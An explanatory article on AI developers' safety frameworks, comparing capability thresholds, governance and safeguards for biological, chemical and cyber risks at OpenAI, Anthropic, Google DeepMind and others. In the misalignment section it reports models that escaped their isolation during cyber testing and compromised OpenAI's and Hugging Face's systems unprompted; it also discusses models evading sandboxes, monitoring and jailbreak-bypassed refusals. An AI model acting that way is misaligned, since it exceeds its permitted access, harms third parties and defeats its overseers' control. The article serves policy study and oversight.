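# Critical capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and the safeguards required before release

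## How AI developers came to publish safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and the protections it will have in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents deal mainly with very large harms and leave everyday faults, such as wrong answers, to other policies. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

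Many of the rules apply when a company wants to release a model. Others apply earlier, while the company is training the model, testing it or using it in-house, and are hard to understand without some idea of what happens in those stages.

### From training to release

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it has only learned to continue text.

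Reinforcement learning then trains the model to complete tasks. The model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage a model may already be acting on real computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some research runs that let models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

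During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so staff can test it while training continues. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test for dangerous abilities before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. The April 2025 version is looser on this point. OpenAI will now pick a checkpoint to assess if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

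Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work, such as writing the company's code or running its experiments. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to people outside the company, whether a few trusted customers or the whole public. The beta version of OpenAI's framework used "deployment" only for external release. The 2025 version also covers significant agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that the company uses only in-house. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separated research, internal deployment and external deployment into three stages, with safeguards for each.

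The weights also matter because someone can steal them. People usually use a released model through the developer's servers, where the company can block requests or ban users. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without those controls and retrain it to stop refusing requests. This risk begins once the company has a capable checkpoint, whether or not it plans to release the model.

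### Misuse and misalignment

The frameworks address two main ways a model could cause a disaster. One is misuse, in which a person uses the model as a tool to do harm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, gave the example of a biological weapon in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wrote that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build such a weapon already, and that a future model might spread that expertise by taking would-be terrorists through the laboratory protocols in detail.

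Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or actions that its developer did not intend, and it can occur without a malicious user. In one example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and staff had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Screening customers or banning abusive accounts would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

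For that reason, OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The two dangers can overlap, because an outside attacker might subvert a model that then causes harm on its own.

### The first frameworks

METR developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 in consultation with several other parties. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR published its own explanation of the idea a week later. Part of the appeal was political. METR argued that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it far too early to worry could both accept a conditional rule. Development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities that the developer could not yet handle, and otherwise continue.

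METR's biological example shows how such a rule works. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer must be able to prevent all users, including employees, from getting that help, and must also be able to protect the model's weights from theft. If the developer cannot prevent users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. The general rule is "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place", and a developer without Y may have to halt further training as well as release.

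The scheme depends on the quality of the tests, as METR acknowledged. METR called the science of such testing very new, and was not sure that anyone could build measures that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's first policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework on 18 December 2023. It graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels",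 the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Governments then took up the practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, alongside the large American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

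From the start, the commitments applied before a model's release. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, calls for companies to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" and to build robust security for unreleased model weights. Companies choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

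Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the same month, also covers twelve developers. Eight signatories still had no framework, well after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document dealt with on-device AI.

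The twelve documents have less in common than the shared label suggests. METR checked each of them for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
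| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company promised some protection at deployment, but a third named no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Three (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) had no capability thresholds, which are the "if" half of the rule. The table also makes current commitments look slightly stronger than they are, because METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with a less binding one.

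### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, reviews a model's test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can decide without the group, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster".

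The board of directors sits above them and can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) reported in an update for the Paris summit that the board works through a Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024 and which oversees major model releases.

The beta assigned the groundwork to another unit, the Preparedness team, which was to run the tests and report monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The 2025 framework's appendix on decisions does not assign that team a role by name. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

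Anthropic gives the equivalent work to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy and approves relevant decisions on development and deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this officer and the chief executive together judge whether the company's periodic risk report is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board. The trust receives regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a risk report, and must approve the reviewers.

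The officer and the chief executive cannot act alone if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the report. OpenAI's framework has no matching requirement. OpenAI's board may step in, but a release does not need the board's consent.

So in both companies, the people who first decide whether a model is too dangerous also run the business that wants to use or sell it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by an advocacy group, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks. But it concludes that these have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority to decide.

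The frameworks began as voluntary documents. The Seoul text calls its commitments voluntary, and Anthropic still describes its policy that way. A company could therefore write the rules, judge its own compliance and then change the rules. Anthropic did all of this fairly openly in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

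By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while others press on, the world may end up less safe. METR had foreseen this problem in 2023 and suggested that a framework might allow a developer to continue in such a case, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

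METR had also written that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. California legislators have since acted on the same view by passing Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

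## What a capability threshold is, and how High differs from Critical

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do, that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. OpenAI sets one at the point where a model could give someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Once a model can do this, OpenAI's framework requires the company to apply the safeguards specified for that threshold.

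A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. If a company keeps a model with the specified ability on an isolated computer and lets five trusted biologists use it, the risk may be small, but the model has still crossed the threshold. A risk threshold limits the harm itself or its probability. Some documents use both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers by capability. OpenAI also estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be, and judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

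Test scores are evidence, but not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have the capability. But a model could reach such a score by learning to answer exam questions about laboratory work, without being much help to a novice in the lab. OpenAI therefore considers other evidence before deciding whether a model has reached the capability threshold. METR names xAI and Magic as companies that, by contrast, heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks.

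A compute threshold, by contrast, is based on how much computing power went into training a model. Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which models a law covers. OpenAI's governance framework therefore relies on them, but its Preparedness Framework does not. Compute is an imperfect guide to ability. By 2025, for example, advances in reasoning had allowed OpenAI to add new capabilities with less training than before.

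Nearly all the thresholds in these frameworks apply to a particular field, such as biology or hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for a more general limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability belongs in one of these categories if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon meets all five criteria.

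The risk is plausible because there is an identifiable path from the model to the harm. A person with basic training who gets stuck in the laboratory could use the model to find out what went wrong, and then make a pathogen they could not have made alone. The risk is measurable because testers can question the model about each stage of the work. OpenAI tests five stages, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. The risk is severe because an attack with a contagious disease could kill thousands of people.

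The risk is less obviously "net new", since biological weapons are much older than AI. OpenAI asks whether anyone could already bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of about 2021. A novice could not, so the risk counts as new. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. For example, withdrawing a model after a biological attack would not stop the epidemic.

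Some serious dangers do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a threshold. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it moved that subject to its Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It also dropped persuasion, one of the four areas in the 2023 beta, saying that it did not fit the criteria and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI must still do its part, even though society may have to respond too.

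The objection is strongest for very persuasive models. In the beta, OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. That seems severe. The subject has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's governance framework includes "harmful manipulation" among its risks, though the company calls its approach there exploratory.

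### What High and Critical require

A model reaches High when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It reaches Critical when they create a real danger of a "qualitatively new threat vector", one with no close precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented ones.

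The levels also differ in when safeguards are due. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. It must protect the model with security controls earlier, while it is still developing it. The other requirements at High depend on the area:

| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
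| Biology and chemistry | Required | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

The table does not make clear that, elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for models that are High or Critical in any area and can carry out long plans without human direction.

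OpenAI applies the same rule to every risk category at the Critical level. It must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The company says its approach at this level must withstand malicious insiders and outsiders as well as a misaligned model.

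Neither level permanently bars a model from release. OpenAI had already rated other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity when it announced its first Critical designation in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. It announced the release of the Critical-rated model two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026).

### From four levels to two

The beta instead had four levels and gave each model two scores in each area. OpenAI would run the same tests on a version without safeguards, including variants specially trained for misuse, and on a version with them. The score without safeguards determined how tightly the company had to guard the model, while the score with safeguards determined whether it could release the model or develop it further. A model that scored critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if safeguards lowered its score to high.

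This approach treated safeguards as if they removed a model's dangerous abilities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices who writes at ailabwatch, called it deeply confused. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it refuses the questions. Users can still get at those abilities if they find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals.

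In the 2025 version, a model's level depends only on its capability, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. The company noted in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. It also dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the process.

The new structure makes more sense, but in adopting it OpenAI dropped a defined limit on the risk that remains at release. The beta required that risk to be medium or lower and described what medium meant in each area. The 2025 version requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman objected that this gives almost no information, since it would be the right standard for any dangerous capability at any level.

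OpenAI also changed which abilities counted as Critical. In the beta, a model that enabled anyone to make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon was Critical, because it would extend access as far as possible. The 2025 definition has no such clause, which fits the new rule that wider access to known weapons belongs at High. As a result, a model could put known weapons within almost everyone's reach without becoming Critical.

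### What other companies mean by "critical"

Other developers use "critical" differently. Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains.

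In the version of DeepMind's framework that METR quotes, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". This does not require a new kind of threat, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" also mark the point at which a model could cause severe public safety risks and needs safeguards.

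The version of Meta's framework current in December 2025 started from a list of catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. A model reached "critical risk" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios. One listed outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta would stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk, so its critical level was a risk threshold in a way that OpenAI's is not.

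Microsoft's framework uses the same four level names as OpenAI's beta framework. Its critical level includes a model that makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would put the same model at High, unless it could also help experts create dangerous new weapons or do all the work itself. So if only one of two companies has a "critical" model, a reader cannot tell from the label which company's model is more dangerous.

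### Why Anthropic gave up its safety levels

Anthropic used to have a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a specific list of required controls. A sufficiently capable model had to have the controls for the next level up. At first, "ASL" referred to both models and their safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to groups of safeguards and used capability thresholds to determine when it needed stronger ones.

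The levels still did not fit models' capabilities very well. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may, for instance, be well ahead in biology but behind in automating research.

Since February 2026 the policy has had a table instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds:

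- help with making known chemical or biological weapons;
- help with making novel ones;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings;
- automated research in key fields, including AI itself.

For each threshold, one column lists Anthropic's own plans and another lists its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. It also describes measures that this case will probably need.

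Anthropic concluded that it was "overly rigid" to list controls in advance for abilities that no model yet had. It could not say in detail which tests would be conclusive or which safeguards would work. An argument can use whatever evidence is available when it is made. Anthropic admits that two developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

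Like OpenAI's scheme, the table separates known weapons from novel ones, but the distinction has much smaller consequences. When a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats, but development does not automatically stop.

The entry for misaligned systems is also unusual for a capability threshold, because it depends partly on how a model is used. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act alone and avoid detection. Two companies could have identical models, and only the one that put its model in charge of important work would cross the threshold.

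### A known attack at a thousandth of the price

OpenAI's distinction between old and new routes to harm is easy to apply to a pathogen unlike any that exists, but harder to apply to a model that only makes a familiar kind of cyberattack a thousand times cheaper.

Suppose an attack on a company's computers costs criminals $1 million in skilled labour and does $200 million of damage. If the model's help cuts the cost to $1,000, the same $1 million pays for a thousand attacks. If defences stay the same, those attacks do $200 billion of damage, which is severe harm by OpenAI's definition, although no single attack comes close to it.

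An existing attack that AI makes cheaper counts as new when OpenAI decides which capabilities to track, because the "net new" criterion takes account of scale and cost. But it seems to count as an existing attack when OpenAI chooses a capability level, since OpenAI defines High in cybersecurity as removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, and the danger it has in mind is a greater volume of existing attacks.

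There is still a case for Critical, because OpenAI sometimes treats a large enough change in degree as a change in kind. A model that could make a regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help would be Critical, even if the pathogen was already known. In AI research, a model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI also cited the "unprecedented and massive scale" of possible attacks when it explained, in the beta version of its framework, why automated weapons-making belonged at the top level. A thousandfold drop in price might also make attacks possible on that scale.

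High still seems the better classification here. OpenAI worries about novel cyber operations mainly because they are unpredictable, whereas defenders already know this attack and can prepare for it. Most of the harm from low prices also comes once many criminals have the model. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards at release and protection against theft, which address that risk fairly directly.

If the model can carry out all thousand attacks by itself, one misaligned copy inside the company could be enough to carry them out. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, so training and early testing could go ahead without them.

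OpenAI has since made the distinction between High and Critical slightly less clear. The middle cyber tier in its governance framework has almost the same description as High, but its examples include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting weaknesses, so a model can evidently do some new things without reaching the top tier.

### Vague definitions and the case for judgment

Critics have complained about the wording since the beta. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the beta but asked for numbers. To rate a model's persuasiveness, for example, he thought OpenAI should specify how many people it could persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He also thought that High and Critical were too close together. In the beta, helping an expert create a novel weapon was High and helping with a "highly dangerous" novel weapon was Critical, but a model that could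 do one in a test could probably do the other for a determined expert. OpenAI removed that overlap in 2025 by taking novel weapons out of High.

The framework did not add many numbers to its thresholds. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them. The High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks, so a model might make human hackers far more effective and still fall below the threshold.

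Both critics also thought that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity was too high, or at least very high. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer should stop while further training might still take its model to Critical, because a developer that stops on reaching Critical has already built a Critical model. The beta partly provided for this, since OpenAI undertook to act on forecasts as well as results, but forecasts have to come early enough. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after a few days of tests on an existing model, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical. It confirmed the rating less than 17 months after adopting the 2025 definition, so OpenAI had little time even though the threshold had sounded remote.

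The companies defend loose wording mainly by arguing that nobody yet knows how to write better rules. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it believes they offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is "nascent and evolving". Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they might miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. It defined one version of its automated-research threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but revised the details in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

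Judgment can also make a company more careful. OpenAI bases its ratings on all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests were, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out, which a fixed pass mark would not have required. But judgment also lets a company explain away a bad result, and outsiders have trouble telling when it has done so.

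The case for relying on judgment is stronger for tests than for thresholds, because tests go out of date quickly and experts need room to weigh one result against another. OpenAI could still say roughly what share of novices a model would have to help, or how much cheaper an attack would have to become to count as a new kind of threat. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers already calls for measurable risk tiers, which companies define themselves.

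## Thresholds for misuse: biological, chemical and cyber capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a lower threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for new weapons. In April 2026 it added tracked levels, one of which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

### Known weapons and new ones

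To reach OpenAI's High level, a model must give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means OpenAI counts only help beyond what the novice could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The company expects such a model to make terrorist attacks with familiar agents more likely and more frequent.

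A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top class because they spread easily and kill a large share of their victims. It could also reach Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or novel biological agent without human help. OpenAI thinks that spreading the ability to create such new threats could lead to millions of deaths. The second criterion mentions only biological agents, so a model that could make a known chemical weapon without human help would not obviously be Critical.

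Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can replace the rare expertise that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. For CB-2, the weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

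Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its levels by "uplift", the extra ability a model gives an attacker who would otherwise have no generative AI.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | How much help | Toward what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | A known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enough to develop the threat, or all the work | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated or new biological agent |
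| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Not stated | "Significantly" | A weapon with potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded, well-trained team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | A new weapon with effects like COVID-19's or worse |
| DeepMind critical level | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm | Severe harm |
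| DeepMind tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough for a "material risk" of attack | Significant but not severe harm |

### How much the differences matter

The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose that each of five successive models makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it. No single increase looks alarming, but the fifth model makes success about two and a half times as likely as it was at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline reveals this cumulative increase. The baseline's date also matters, because help that a chatbot could already give in 2023 counts toward OpenAI's High level but not toward Anthropic's CB-2.

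A drawback of a fixed baseline is that a model can cross the threshold even if a rival's public model already offers the same help. DeepMind accounts for this later, when it judges the risk remaining after safeguards. If another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk.

None of the three companies puts a number on the amount of help. A ratio alone would not be enough. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million triples it, while a model that raises it from 30% to 50% increases it by only two-thirds but is far more dangerous.

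Google DeepMind's idea of expected harm, which combines the probability of an attack with its size, handles this better. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes considering how much additional harm could result if a model helped a relevant attacker in a given scenario. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" covers this case if "severe" describes the attack, but probably not if it describes the increase in expected harm.

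The upper thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic also assume different users. OpenAI's concerns an expert who could go further with the model's help, while Anthropic's concerns a capable team that lacks such an expert. A model that only the world's best specialists could use to do something dangerous might therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2.

Anthropic adopted its present wording in May 2026, saying that it better tracked the threat the company was concerned about. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce expertise and excludes other ways it could help. For instance, a team that already has a specialist might use a model to work several times faster. This seems like a real omission, because such a team is closer to success than the one Anthropic describes.

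OpenAI's definitions may soon change as well. The company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI's cyber thresholds use several terms from computer security. A hardened target is a system whose owners have made it difficult to attack, for example by installing updates promptly, removing unneeded features and limiting what each user can do. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had no days to fix. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. An end-to-end attack covers every step from finding a way in to achieving the final aim, such as stealing data. A model that can automate one can carry out all these steps without a person.

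OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach High and two ways to reach Critical. In each case one is enough.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attacks | Automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Individual flaws | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Produces working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention |

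The High and Critical levels differ in how well protected the targets are, how many of them the model can break into, and whether it can devise a new plan of attack. Models at either level may find new flaws and work without people. A model that found an unknown flaw in a little-used shop program and broke into every shop that ran it would probably be High. A model that could do the same to many well-defended browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers would be Critical. Classifying cases in between depends heavily on how "many" and "reasonably" are interpreted.

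Besides misuse by criminals, OpenAI worries that a High model that can hack and pursue long plans by itself might get past the company's own sandboxes (isolated computers for running a model safely) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk, including biological ones.

Google DeepMind has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale. DeepMind studies how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks, so making a familiar attack a thousand times cheaper could count towards this level. DeepMind does not recommend its strictest security for these models' weights, partly because defenders could use automation too.

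Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. It covers catastrophes on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and a cyberattack alone may not be severe enough. Mowshowitz understood this argument but found the omission odd "even now", and thought that in practice Anthropic had to deal with cyber risk. The system card (the safety document published with a model) for Anthropic's newest models does include a cyber section, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But a model with the hacking ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical would not cross an Anthropic threshold for that ability alone.

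Stein-Perlman argued at ailabwatch that the stakes of misuse are relatively low when people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the first serious misuse could start an epidemic. It fails for both once someone has stolen the weights.

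### The first models at the lower levels

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections that its policy then required for models capable of helping novices with such weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them early because it thought its next models might need them, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard, according to the models' shared system card.

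Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and called its decision "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI). The model's knowledge of these weapons had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Perrigo reported in TIME that, in internal tests, Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

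One of those tests was a controlled trial in which people without the model competed with people who had it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes its design:

- Each group had 8 to 10 participants, whom Anthropic hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor.
- Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon.
- The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed.
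- The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

At the time, the institute found no such trial at the other six developers it examined: DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

OpenAI reached its own lower threshold, High, soon afterwards. In April 2025 it believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI later recalled that its models were approaching High in biology by June, and it first applied that level to a model later that year. It says it first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its first Critical rating followed about seven months later.

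Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical capability level. After an alert, Google DeepMind studies the model more closely and prepares a response, but it may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and adjust the alert. An alert at Google DeepMind is therefore weaker evidence of dangerous capability than a High rating at OpenAI.

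By 2026, the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models had reached the upper threshold, CB-2. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this judgment "much less clear" than before. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

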